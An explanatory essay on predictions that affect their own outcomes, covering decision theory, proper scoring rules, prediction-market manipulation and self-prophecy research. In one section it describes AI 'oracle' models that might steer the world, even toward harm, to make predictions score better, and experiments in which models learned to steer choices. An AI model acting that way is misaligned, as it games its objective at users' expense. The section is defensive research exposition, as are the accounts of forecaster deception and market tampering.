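White sees a tension between two plausible ideas. People have a duty to manage their own faults, and they can do that only if they predict them. But someone who treats his future choices as facts to plan around seems to be avoiding responsibility for them. White's example is a man who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away, as if he had no say in the matter.

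Berislav Marušić argued in 2015 that such predictions are evasive whenever the act is up to the person. He argued that people should decide what to do by weighing the reasons for and against it, not by asking what the evidence suggests they will do. White disagrees. Suppose you would like to call your mother on Mother's Day but expect that you would say something cruel. You can admit that a resolution made now may not last through the call and still accept that you alone would be responsible for what you said. White thinks you may well be right to send an email instead.

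But he doesn't think every prediction of failure is a good excuse. Suppose Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will get a laugh. A simple comparison of expected values supports his choice, because if he is going to betray his friend anyway, it's better to get a laugh than nothing.

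White answers with a rule about which reasons count. Each case has a best course, a second-best and a worst. A reason to prefer the second-best course to the worst does not count if it is also a reason to prefer the second-best to the best, because better reasons have already outweighed that reason.

| | Best | Second-best | Worst | Reason for the second-best | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
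| Mother's Day | A kind call | An email | A cruel call | It spares her feelings | Yes, because a kind call would too |
| Pierre | Keeping the secret | Telling it now for a laugh | Telling it later for nothing | The laugh | No, because keeping the secret would mean giving up the laugh |

If Pierre instead revealed the secret now because he expected to blurt it out later, when it would hurt his friend more, his reason would count.

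The rule can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose the 6 points for declining consist of 4 for the substitute's review and 2 for his free weekends. The free weekends are a reason to decline even if he would have written the review, so White's rule excludes them. Under the rule, he should compare 10p with 4 and accept if his chance of writing is above 40%. If his chance is 50%, he should therefore accept under White's rule, although he should decline under the ordinary calculation.

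White admits that revealing the secret now would be better overall than revealing it later for nothing. Under his rule, Pierre must therefore ignore a real benefit, which will bother anyone who thinks only outcomes matter. But Pierre's prediction deserves less trust than it gets in the calculation, because he has an interest in believing it and, by acting on it, makes sure that it comes true.

Another of White's characters, Patty, is giving up smoking. She keeps an almost full pack because she will probably relapse, and keeping it would then save her about $10. White's rule allows this, since saving money doesn't conflict with giving up. Yet keeping the pack seems wrong, and White considers, but doesn't commit to, a further rule against giving much weight to such savings. Patty may not need that rule, because cigarettes in the house make a relapse more likely. If throwing them away raised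 her chance of success by even one percentage point, it would be worth $10 to anyone who valued quitting at $1,000.

### Credences that affect their own truth

Patty's low opinion of her chances lowers them by affecting what she does with the pack. In other cases, a belief affects the outcome more directly. Hilary Greaves published several such cases in 2013 to test the idea that people should have whatever credences are most accurate.

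In *Leap*, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and confidence helps. If his credence that he will succeed is c, his chance of success is also c. Every credence therefore fits the facts. His expected Brier score, the squared error used earlier for weather forecasts, is

c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c)

This is 0.25 if he is 50% confident, 0.09 if he is 10% or 90% confident, and 0 if he is certain either way. If only accuracy mattered, he should be certain, but it would make no difference whether he was certain of landing safely or of falling. Bob's reason to prefer the first is that he wants to live, which has nothing to do with accuracy.

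In *Promotion*, Alice's insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, and she is bad at hiding how confident she is. If her credence that he will promote her is c, her chance of promotion is 1 − c, so her credence matches the chance only at 0.5. Her expected squared error, 1 − 3c + 3c², is also lowest at 0.5, so she doesn't have to choose between matching the chance and minimizing her expected error.

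In *Imps*, the most accurate beliefs conflict with the evidence. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain of what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. With a credence of 50% for each, her total squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, all of it from the children in the summerhouse. If she can convince herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of it. Her total error is then only 1, from her false belief about the first child. With fewer than five children in the summerhouse, the false belief would not reduce her total error. Greaves concluded that maximising accuracy can require beliefs that are plainly irrational.

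In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply that Greaves counts only eleven of Emily's beliefs. One claim left out is that there is a child in front of her if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily believes her eyes, she gives this claim 50%, which is its true chance. If she takes the bribe, the claim is certain to be true, but she is certain that it is false. The eleven claims can be true or false in 2,048 combinations, and each set of combinations corresponds to a claim. Over all these claims, Emily's average squared error is about 0.25 if she believes her eyes and 0.5 if she takes the bribe, because she is then completely wrong about half of them.

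A weather example shows why such compound claims matter. Ankita gives a storm a 75% chance of coming on Wednesday and a 25% chance of coming on Thursday. Bojan gives rain a 0% chance every day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Bojan does better, with a total squared error of 1 against Ankita's 1.125, although only Ankita knew that a storm was coming.

The reply defeats *Imps* as Greaves wrote it, but Joyce and Weatherson admit that it doesn't cover milder bribes. If Emily could gain certain knowledge of ten other facts by lowering one credence from 50% to 25%, the trade might well make her more accurate overall. The reply also gives equal weight to an enormous number of claims that nobody would think of.

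In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein give an answer that would also cover the milder bribes. They judge the act of adopting a credence by its effects, and the credence itself by how well it fits the world. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if he buys margarine and the detective writes butter, the mistake is in her notes. Beliefs are like the detective's notes. She could make her notes accurate by slipping butter into his basket, but her job is to record what he buys.

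Adopting the false belief would make Emily more accurate overall, so it may be a successful act. But once she held the belief, credences that also acknowledged the child in front of her would fit the world better than her own. Konek and Levinstein therefore call her irrational for being in that state. Their test resembles the one for a stable forecast, which compares the forecast with rivals on the data it has already produced. The bribe would appeal to someone looking for the optimal forecast instead. In *Leap*, every credence passes Konek and Levinstein's test. If Bob is 30% confident, his chance is 30% and no other credence fits that chance better, and the same is true at 90%. He therefore needs some other basis for choosing a credence.

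### When accuracy favours incoherence

Coherent credences obey the laws of probability, so a person's credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 100%. A well-known argument for coherence is that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth whatever the truth is. Michael Caie argued in 2013 that this fails when credences affect the truth. His example was a sentence that refers to the believer's own credence in it, but the same problem arises with a scanner that reads a woman's mind and lights a lamp if and only if her credence that the lamp is lit is below 50%.

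| Credence that it is lit | Credence that it is not | The lamp | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | On | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | On | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Off | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Off | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | Off | 2 |

The most accurate credences she can have are 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5. By the usual argument, she should replace them with 0.25 and 0.75, which would halve her error from 0.25 to 0.125 if the lamp stayed off. But the change turns the lamp on, and her error rises to 1.125.

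Konek and Levinstein say that their answer to Greaves also applies to Caie. If the woman has credence 0.5 that the lamp is lit and 1 that it is off, she is certain that it is off, so by her own judgment 0 would be a better credence than 0.5 that it is lit. Her incoherent credences therefore fail the test of fit, however well they score. Joyce has answered Caie similarly, by asking whether a person would still endorse her credences once she had them.

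This removes the case for incoherence, but it doesn't settle what she should believe. If she moves to 0 and 1, and knows it, she can work out that the lamp is now on. If she always knows her exact credences, none will satisfy her, just as no published forecast could be right about the government with the water reserve. She can avoid this problem if her self-knowledge is imperfect. Few people can tell a credence of 49.9% from one of 50.1% by introspection. If she can't either, she might be 50% confident that the lamp is lit and also 50% confident that her credence is below the threshold. Those credences are coherent and agree with each other.

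Andy Egan and Adam Elga asked in 2005 what people should do if they learn that their beliefs about some subject tend to be false. Often they can easily correct for the error. For example, a hiker whose sense of direction is wrong four times in five can be 80% confident that the village is to the right when her hunch is that it is to the left.

The remedy fails if the corrected beliefs are the ones that tend to be false. Suppose she is 80% confident that the village is to the left and also thinks that whichever side she favours is wrong 80% of the time. She would then also have to be 80% confident that it is to the right. If she is coherent and knows which side she favours, she is at least 50% confident in that side, so she can't think she is more than 50% likely to be wrong. Egan and Elga concluded that nobody can rationally regard herself as such an "anti-expert". Someone with strong evidence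 that her opinions on a subject tend to be false should stop holding them.

This advice works for Alice, because a credence of 0.5 in her promotion is correct. It works less well for the woman with the lamp. A friend who has read the scanner's manual can be certain that, if the woman's credences are coherent, she is never more than 50% confident of the truth about the lamp. Even if the woman reads the same manual, she can't coherently agree with the friend while she knows exactly what her own credence is.

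## Paying forecasters who can influence the outcome

In Greaves's story about the children in the summerhouse, Emily could become more accurate by believing something false. A forecaster paid for accuracy faces a similar temptation, except that she chooses what to tell a client rather than what to believe.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets her best expected score by stating her honest probability. If she thinks rain has a 70% chance and says so, she expects a squared error of 0.21. If she says 80%, she expects a worse score of 0.22. Boeken and colleagues point out that when John McCarthy wrote about such rules in 1956, he explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event. A forecaster who can influence it can also improve her score by making the event easier to predict, as the bank in the loan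 example could.

### A lie that nobody checks

Boeken and colleagues adapt a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. A client must choose between action 0, which succeeds 50% of the time, and action 1, which succeeds 25% of the time. The client asks a forecaster for both probabilities and takes the action with the higher forecast. Suppose the client is a charity and the actions are two job-training courses. The forecaster's pay is minus her Brier score for the course the charity runs.

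If the forecaster is honest, the charity takes action 0 and her expected score is −0.25. If she says 20% for action 0 and 25% for action 1, the charity takes action 1 and her expected score is about −0.19. If her fee is $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error, she would earn $750 on average by being honest and $812.50 by lying. The lie also halves the charity's chance of success.

Nobody finds out that she lied about one course, because the charity never runs it. Her forecast for the other course is correct, so after a hundred such choices she would have a well-calibrated record. She could also get action 1 chosen by raising its forecast to 51%, but the charity would then test that figure, and her expected score would be −0.26.

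The forecaster has a reason to lie here because the better action is harder to predict. If action 0 succeeded 90% of the time, honesty would earn her −0.09 and she would gain nothing by steering the charity away from it. Othman and Sandholm proved that the conflict is general when a client always takes the best-looking action. No symmetric scoring rule then guarantees both an honest forecast of the best action and the choice of that action. (A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the client does not have to say which ones she wants.)

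### Why no ordinary rule works for every client

Boeken and colleagues proved a broader impossibility theorem about ordinary scoring rules, which use only the forecast for the action taken and the outcome that followed. No such rule can guarantee correct forecasts for every way clients might respond to them, even if forecasts affect outcomes only through the client's choice of action. The theorem applies to any rule that, like the Brier score, can give a slightly wrong forecast of an event that is easy to predict a better score than a correct forecast of one that is hard to predict.

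The proof uses an example in which action 0 succeeds 50% of the time and action 1 only 10% of the time. The client takes action 1 if the forecast for it is exactly 20%, and otherwise takes action 0. If the forecaster honestly says 10%, the client takes action 0 and her expected score is −0.25. If she says 20%, the client takes action 1, whose outcome is easier to predict, and her expected score is −0.10. This time she has misstated the chance for the action that the client takes, so anyone who keeps records can see the error, but she still gets a better expected score than if she had been honest. A similar construction works for clients who take every action at least occasionally.

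Few clients behave like this. The theorem shows that a scoring rule can't ensure honest forecasts without some knowledge of how the client chooses or some information beyond a single outcome. Each known remedy supplies one or the other.

### Ways to pay for honesty

The table shows the forecaster's expected pay under each of these remedies in the charity's original choice, both if she is honest and if she says 20% for action 0 and 25% for action 1.

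| How the charity pays her | Honest | Lying |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 1 point for a success | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 point for a success, plus up to 0.2 for accuracy | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Brier score divided by the chance of taking the action | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| Estimated inaccuracy, as a penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score minus that of an honest rival | 0 | −0.09 |

Paying for success gives the forecaster a share of the value the client gets from the outcome. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that this leads to the best action. But the client must put a value on every possible outcome, which is easy for a charity that only counts jobs and hard for a government. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the method can fail if outcomes change what the client wants or her ability to report it honestly. The forecasts may also be worthless, because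 a forecaster who gives two actions a 99% and a 1% chance of success gets the same action chosen, and the same pay, as one who gives them 50% and 25%.

A small accuracy bonus partly fixes those figures. Boeken and colleagues prove that such a bonus is safe if its maximum is smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. The charity's actions differ by 0.25, so a bonus of up to 0.2 is safe. The forecaster then loses more by steering the charity to the worse action than she could gain from the bonus, and once the charity has taken the better action, only an honest forecast for it earns her the full expected bonus. She can still say anything about the rejected action that makes it look worse.

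The client has to know the smallest difference before she hears the forecasts. If she overestimates it, the damage is limited, because the forecaster will give up some of the client's success only if the bonus makes up for it. With a maximum bonus of 0.2, the charity will lose less than 0.2.

Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the client should choose partly at random. Suppose the charity takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divides the Brier score by the probability of the action it took. This multiplies the rare action's score by 100, which offsets how rarely it is taken, so on average the two forecasts count equally toward the forecaster's pay. She gains nothing by steering the charity's choice, and lying about either action lowers her expected pay. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that a client can come close to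 always taking the best action by giving desirable actions high probabilities.

This remedy gets honest forecasts for every action, but the charity must run the worse course one time in a hundred, and the forecaster can then lose up to 100 points. Cutting the chance to one in 10,000 raises the possible loss to 10,000 points. A doctor could not withhold a treatment she expected to save a patient just to keep a forecaster honest. Hudson also doubts that human decision-makers know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

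Another approach is to stop rewarding predictability. The expected Brier loss is (f − p)² for inaccuracy plus p(1 − p) for the event's uncertainty, and a forecaster who steers is trying to shrink the second term. Boeken and colleagues would charge her only for the first, which they call the divergence. The client doesn't know p, but she can estimate it if she takes the same action several times. If the charity runs a course in n towns and it succeeds in a share s of them, the charge is

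(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for luck in s, so the charge equals (f − p)² on average. If the forecaster said 20% and the course succeeds in five towns out of ten, the charge is 0.09 − 0.028 = 0.062. In the earlier loan example, this method would make the accurate forecast of 40% score best, instead of a forecast of 0.

The method needs at least two comparable trials of any action it scores, so it can't be used for a single election. It also gives the forecaster no incentive either to lie or to be honest about action 0, as the two zeros in the table show. The scoring rule therefore would not stop her from taking a small bribe from the firm that sells the other course.

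### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is a contest between two or more forecasters. With two, each receives her own score minus the other's, so the results always add up to zero. If an action whose outcome is easy to predict raises both Brier scores by the same amount, the difference between them does not change.

Hudson first analyses a version in which the client believes the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters understate action 0's prospects, so the charity takes action 1 and each forecaster scores zero. Either forecaster could do better by saying 50% for action 0. The charity would then take that action, and the forecaster would beat a rival who had said 20%, by an average of 0.09. Overstating action 1's prospects fails too, since the charity would take that action and the rival could win by forecasting it honestly. Hudson proved that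 in any equilibrium the client takes her best action and everyone forecasts it correctly. He also proved that any symmetric rule with this property must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, a forecaster can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose the charity averages the two forecasts, which Hudson also allows. Ann knows the true chances, 50% for action 0 and 25% for action 1, but Ben wrongly puts action 1 at 45%. If Ann is honest, the averages are 50% and 35%, the charity takes action 0, and she and Ben tie. If she says 0% for action 0, the average for that action drops to 25%, the charity takes action 1, and she beats Ben by 0.04 because his forecast for action 1 is wrong. Hudson lists unequal information as a question for further work, and it seems the main obstacle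 to using the method with human experts, who are valuable because they know different things.

It may matter less for AI, since the rivals can be two copies of one model. Hudson tested this in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice. With ordinary training, the models were accurate about the action taken but increasingly inaccurate about the others, and the simulated user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved for all actions and the user's results kept improving. In a second experiment, competition between two different predictions from the same model removed steering that the model had already learned, and worked faster than removing the reward for steering.

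All these conditional methods also depend on describing the actions in enough detail. Hudson imagines a professor who asks a forecaster how much he would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The forecaster can still influence what he orders, for example by predicting that he won't enjoy the meal, so that he chooses something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant would leave less room for this. The professor can narrow down the longer list by repeatedly splitting it in half, asking about both halves and discarding one, which would take about ten rounds for 1,000 dishes.

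### How far a score-maximiser will stray

A public forecaster often has to give a single figure, with no list of actions. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked how far such a forecaster will depart from the truth if she cares only about her expected score. They call a forecast honest if she still believes it after publishing it, which makes it a fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about the scoring rule and the range of possible responses, they proved that, except for forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

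Suppose 30% is the accurate public forecast of a strike, and each ten points added to the forecast makes a strike two points more likely. If the forecaster publishes 30%, she expects a Brier loss of 0.210. If she publishes 23.3%, the chance of a strike falls to 28.7%, so she has understated it by 5.3 points. Her expected loss still falls to 0.207, because the outcome is easier to predict when a strike is less likely.

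For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score and a straight-line response like this one, the error of the best-scoring forecast is

slope of the response × distance of the forecast from 50%

unless that forecast is 0% or 100%. Here it is 0.2 × 26.7 = 5.3 points. With a slope of 0.2, the error can therefore never exceed 10 points, and the forecast can't be more than 12.5 points from the fixed point. With a slope of 0.5, the limits are 25 and 50 points. In simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases that reached these limits for every slope up to 0.5. They also tried 948 random responses with five possible outcomes instead of two, and found that errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

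A client could choose a different scoring rule. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed proper rules that keep the error as small as the client likes, but the stakes then vary enormously from one forecast to another. With an exponential rule like theirs, keeping the error to one percentage point at a slope of 0.5 would make a small misstatement near 67% cost the forecaster about 4,000 times as much as the same misstatement near 50%. They proved that the stakes vary in this way under every rule with such a guarantee. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can keep the error as small as the client likes, and the unavoidable error grows with the forecaster's influence.

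Rewarding accuracy also affects which prediction a forecaster chooses when several would be honest. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each be accurate once published. The expected Brier score is the same for 10% and 90%, and worse for 60%.

These results bear on a proposal in AI safety for "oracle" systems, which would make predictions but take no other action. Such a system is meant to be safer than one that pursues goals. But if it chose whichever predictions would score best, it would be using them to influence the world. Hudson gives the extreme example that a dead human is more predictable than a live one.

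Whether a system would steer outcomes depends on how its developers train it. Large language models learn to predict text under a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, but their predictions cannot change text that already exists. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining on past outcomes, like the lender's in the loan example, tends to lead to fixed points. Hudson describes several ways steering could still arise. For instance, developers might keep the models that scored best on live events, or a model might learn to search for high-scoring predictions and continue to do so when it can influence the outcome. No experiment described here found a deployed system steering outcomes, but the proofs show that a proper scoring rule would not discourage it.

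### Traders who change the event

In a prediction market, people forecast by betting. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so its price is roughly the probability the market assigns to the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in a simple model where each trader has little weight, the market's forecast comes close to a fixed point. But a trader with a large bet may be able to make the event happen herself. Each contract she bought for 10 cents would then earn her 90 cents.

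Some payment schemes avoid this problem. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) uses the term "principal-aligned" for scoring rules that encourage forecasters to take actions that benefit the client. For example, a building firm could pay its site manager for predicting that work will finish on time, but only if the work does finish on time. An open market can't work this way because it sells both sides of every bet, so someone who can delay the work may bet that it will finish late.

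Prediction markets are now large enough for this to matter. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that monthly trading on the two biggest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." People on Kalshi and Polymarket had been betting on which words speakers would use during the call. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) puts the size of the market at $84,000. DL News reports that Armstrong told listeners he had been distracted by "tracking the prediction market". Because he said the words, bets that they would be said won. But a trader who had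 studied what Coinbase executives usually talk about could have lost to one who guessed that Armstrong would play a joke.

Influencing other events would do more harm. *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports experts' warnings that such bets could lead to disaster. Someone who has bet that a fire will spread can profit by helping it spread. Better measurement would not prevent this, because the fire would be real.

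### Traders who change the record

A contract pays according to an official source, so a trader can also win by changing what that source records. In April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris twice recorded sudden rises, and Polymarket users who had bet on unusually high temperatures won. NPR (2026) reports that another sensor in Paris did not record a matching rise. After local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause, one winning trader deleted their account. Weather enthusiasts and Polymarket users suggested that someone had warmed the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

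The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) found that betting on each contract was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature contracts that month. Polymarket did not respond to Insurance Journal's questions. The French weather association quoted in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) suspected a betting scam, but in April investigators were still trying to establish what had happened.

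If they were right, the trader changed the proxy but not the target, since Paris was no warmer. The same could happen wherever a contract depends on one source. For example, if a bet pays out based on a newspaper's report of a battle, the bettor has a reason to press the reporter for a correction.

An exchange can more easily prevent traders from changing the record of an event than from changing the event itself, because it can consult more than one source. In August 2026, Kalshi announced that it would use data from The Weather Company to verify some of its weather contracts. *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes this as strengthening the data behind the contracts. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather markets was on pace for $1.1 billion a year, and notes that humans have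 very little control over the weather. But people have more control over a thermometer, so the new data will help only if they don't depend on a single instrument that a trader can reach.

### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Bets on market prices fall between these cases, because the trader really changes the price, but only briefly. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute period than at its start. A trader who has bet on a rise can buy Bitcoin just before the close to push it above its starting price. She may lose a little on the Bitcoin but win much more on the bet.

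Dai and colleagues looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, net buying or selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%. When the bet was nearly even, and a small push was therefore most likely to decide it, the jump was 3.9 times as large as in other periods. About a quarter of the price movement in those close periods reversed within ten seconds, whereas trading on real news would have moved the price for longer.

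They then picked out the 10% of periods with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600 in all. When the late trading went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Heavy selling can overturn a favourite whatever the sellers' motives, so this difference is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators and calculated that those accounts made $8.2 million in these periods over two months, mostly from small traders, who lost $7.6 million. They chose the accounts because of their profits, so a few may only have been lucky.

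Polymarket's response provides better evidence. After Bloomberg reported the findings in July, the exchange announced that it would settle bets on an average price instead of the price at a single instant. From 14 August it used the average over the last 60 seconds, so a push lasting ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The late bursts of trading largely disappeared. If they had come from news or ordinary hedging, the new rule should not have stopped them. Even under the old rule, fifteen-minute contracts had shown an increase of only about 7%, probably because ordinary trading has more time to move the price well away from the line.

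US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these exchanges, repeated in 2026 that this standard covers bets on events. Dai and colleagues argue that the price contracts raise the concern behind the standard. A contract on what one executive will say seems even harder to reconcile with the standard, because averaging can't help when a single person decides the outcome.

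### Moving the price to move the event

A trader can also try to influence an event through the forecast itself. Suppose a candidate has a 45% chance of winning and a rich supporter buys her contracts until they cost 55 cents. He is paying 55 cents for something worth 45, so other traders have a reason to sell to him until the price falls. Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such attempts faded quickly, and one in which a manipulator could make prices more accurate because the chance to profit from his mistakes attracted informed traders.

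*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large biased trader among others who partly follow the market price. If the others treat a price rise as information, they may buy too instead of selling. Some older exchanges limited this risk by capping bets. In 2025, for example, PredictIt's cap was $3,500 per market, too little for one person to move a busy market far.

The supporter may not mind losing money if he thinks of it as campaign spending. If the higher price sets off a bandwagon effect, the candidate's chances improve. Her contracts are then worth more than 45 cents, and he recovers part of what he overpaid.

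## Measured effects of predictions on outcomes

A supporter who buys up his candidate's contracts helps the candidate only if voters respond to the price. Hypothetical figures can illustrate the consequences of a strong or weak response, but researchers have to measure how strong the response actually is. The effects they have found range from none they could detect to the loss of about two-fifths of a web page's clicks.

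### Asking people what they will do

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published three experiments on people who predict their own behaviour. In one, a caller asked people from a city telephone directory whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Three days later another caller made the actual request, both to them and to people who had made no prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give the results of all three:

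| Request | People | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect money for charity | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |
| Sing the national anthem over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Write an essay against one's own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |

People predicted fairly accurately what they went on to do, but not what they would have done if they hadn't been asked to predict. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". People who had predicted their response were more willing to collect money and less willing to sing, so the effect works in both directions. His groups were small, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

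In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987) asked some students the night before the 1984 US presidential election whether they expected to vote. All 32 said they would. Among those whose votes the researchers could check, 87% did, compared with 62% of the students who were not asked. The study had only 60 participants, and the result is just short of significance under a more cautious version of the statistical test. A similar experiment on registering to vote found a difference of about ten percentage points that could easily have been chance.

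Larger studies found much smaller effects. In the 11 tests that Spangenberg and Greenwald collected, the three with more than 300 people had correlations between predicting and acting of 0.09 or less. The other eight, each with fewer than 150 people, ranged from 0.09 to 0.35. Spangenberg and Greenwald suggest explanations for two of the failures to find an effect: turnout in one Seattle election was already 87%, and alumni may have resented a university that asked them to predict their own donations. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Small studies can also appear to show larger effects when those that find none go unpublished.

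Greenwald's callers had asked students to predict whether they would vote, and had also asked those who expected to vote to give their most important reason, so either question could have affected turnout. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich tested the effect of each question in a replication before a presidential primary in March 2000. Their callers drew cards to decide whether to ask a voter for a prediction, a reason, both or neither. J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports no significant difference in turnout between any of the groups in a sample of 1,160 registered voters. An earlier experiment had found an effect only among occasional voters, but the replication found none in that group.

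Researchers have since run enough trials to combine in meta-analyses. These usually report a standardised difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual results. The last column below converts this roughly into the share of people who would do something after being asked about it, if half would do it without being asked.

| Studies | Standardised difference | Share who would act |
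|---|---|---|
| All kinds of behaviour, 116 tests | 0.24 | 61% |
| The same tests, corrected for publication bias | 0.15 | 57% |
| Health behaviour, 43 trials | 0.06 | 53% |
| The 37 of these without a preregistered plan | 0.09 | 54% |
| The 6 with a preregistered plan | −0.02 | 49% |

The first two rows come from *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015). The paper's correction uses the lopsided spread of results to estimate how many unfavourable studies are missing, here 18, and adds them back in. Asking people to predict their behaviour had a larger effect (0.29) than asking about their intentions (0.12). The effect was also larger in laboratories (0.38) than outside them (0.17), and it shrank as the time between question and act increased. For risky or undesirable behaviour, the average effect was close to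 zero.

The health figures come from *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020). It concludes that the effect is genuine but small and inconsistent, and reports that an effect of 0.07 remained in the trials with the lowest risk of bias. The six preregistered trials deserve more weight than they get in this conclusion, because they include more than half of all the participants and researchers who register a plan in advance cannot quietly drop a disappointing outcome. Their combined result is compatible with an average increase of at most about two percentage points. The six trials used very different questions and outcome measures, so a particular question may still have a real effect.

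A more recent review reports more positive results. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* (Long, Huberts and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 comparisons from seven papers and found that patients who filled in questionnaires were 17% more likely to have the outcome under study, such as attending a health check. An increase of that size would raise a 50% attendance rate to about 58%. But the review does not include the largest trial in Miles and colleagues' analysis, which sent nearly 40,000 people an invitation to bowel cancer screening, with or without a questionnaire, and found that the questionnaire made no difference.

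*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, which gives expert advice on the problem, lists pedometer use among the areas with the most compelling evidence of reactivity, particularly when wearers can see their own step counts. It also cites randomised studies in which people reported more anxiety after completing questionnaires about the consequences of illness. In both cases, researchers running a trial could mistake the effect of measurement for the effect of the treatment.

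### Expecting pupils to do well

The best-known study of the effect of other people's expectations is Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). They picked pupils at random at a Californian elementary school and told teachers that a test had identified these pupils as about to make rapid progress. Time's *Teachers Blooming by Deception* reports that the chosen pupils' IQ scores rose by an average of 12.22 points and the other pupils' by 8.42.

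Nearly all of that 3.8-point difference came from the youngest children. The chosen first-graders gained 27.4 points and the chosen second-graders 16.5, but these two grades included only 19 of the school's 65 chosen pupils. In the four higher grades, chosen pupils gained about 8.8 points and the rest 7.8, as calculated from the published averages.

Some of the scores are also hard to believe, and picking the names at random could not make up for a bad test. The psychologist Richard Snow pointed out in 1995 that one chosen child's score had gone from 17 to 110 and another's from 111 to 208. The test's makers had established norms only for scores between 60 and 160, and when Snow left out scores beyond that range, the effect disappeared.

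Rosenthal soon tried to repeat the result at a school in another part of the country and found no benefit. Jussim and Harber reviewed 35 years of such research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005). Slightly over a third of the replications had found a statistically significant effect. That is many more than chance would produce if expectations did nothing, unless many failed attempts went unpublished. Jussim and Harber concluded that the effects are real but typically small, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 between expectation and later achievement. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation in pupils' results.

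They also concluded that teachers' expectations may predict achievement more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. The effects did not build up much from year to year and seemed more likely to fade, though they may be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups. Jussim's later book chapter, *Teacher Expectations*, calls the effects "generally weak, fragile, and fleeting".

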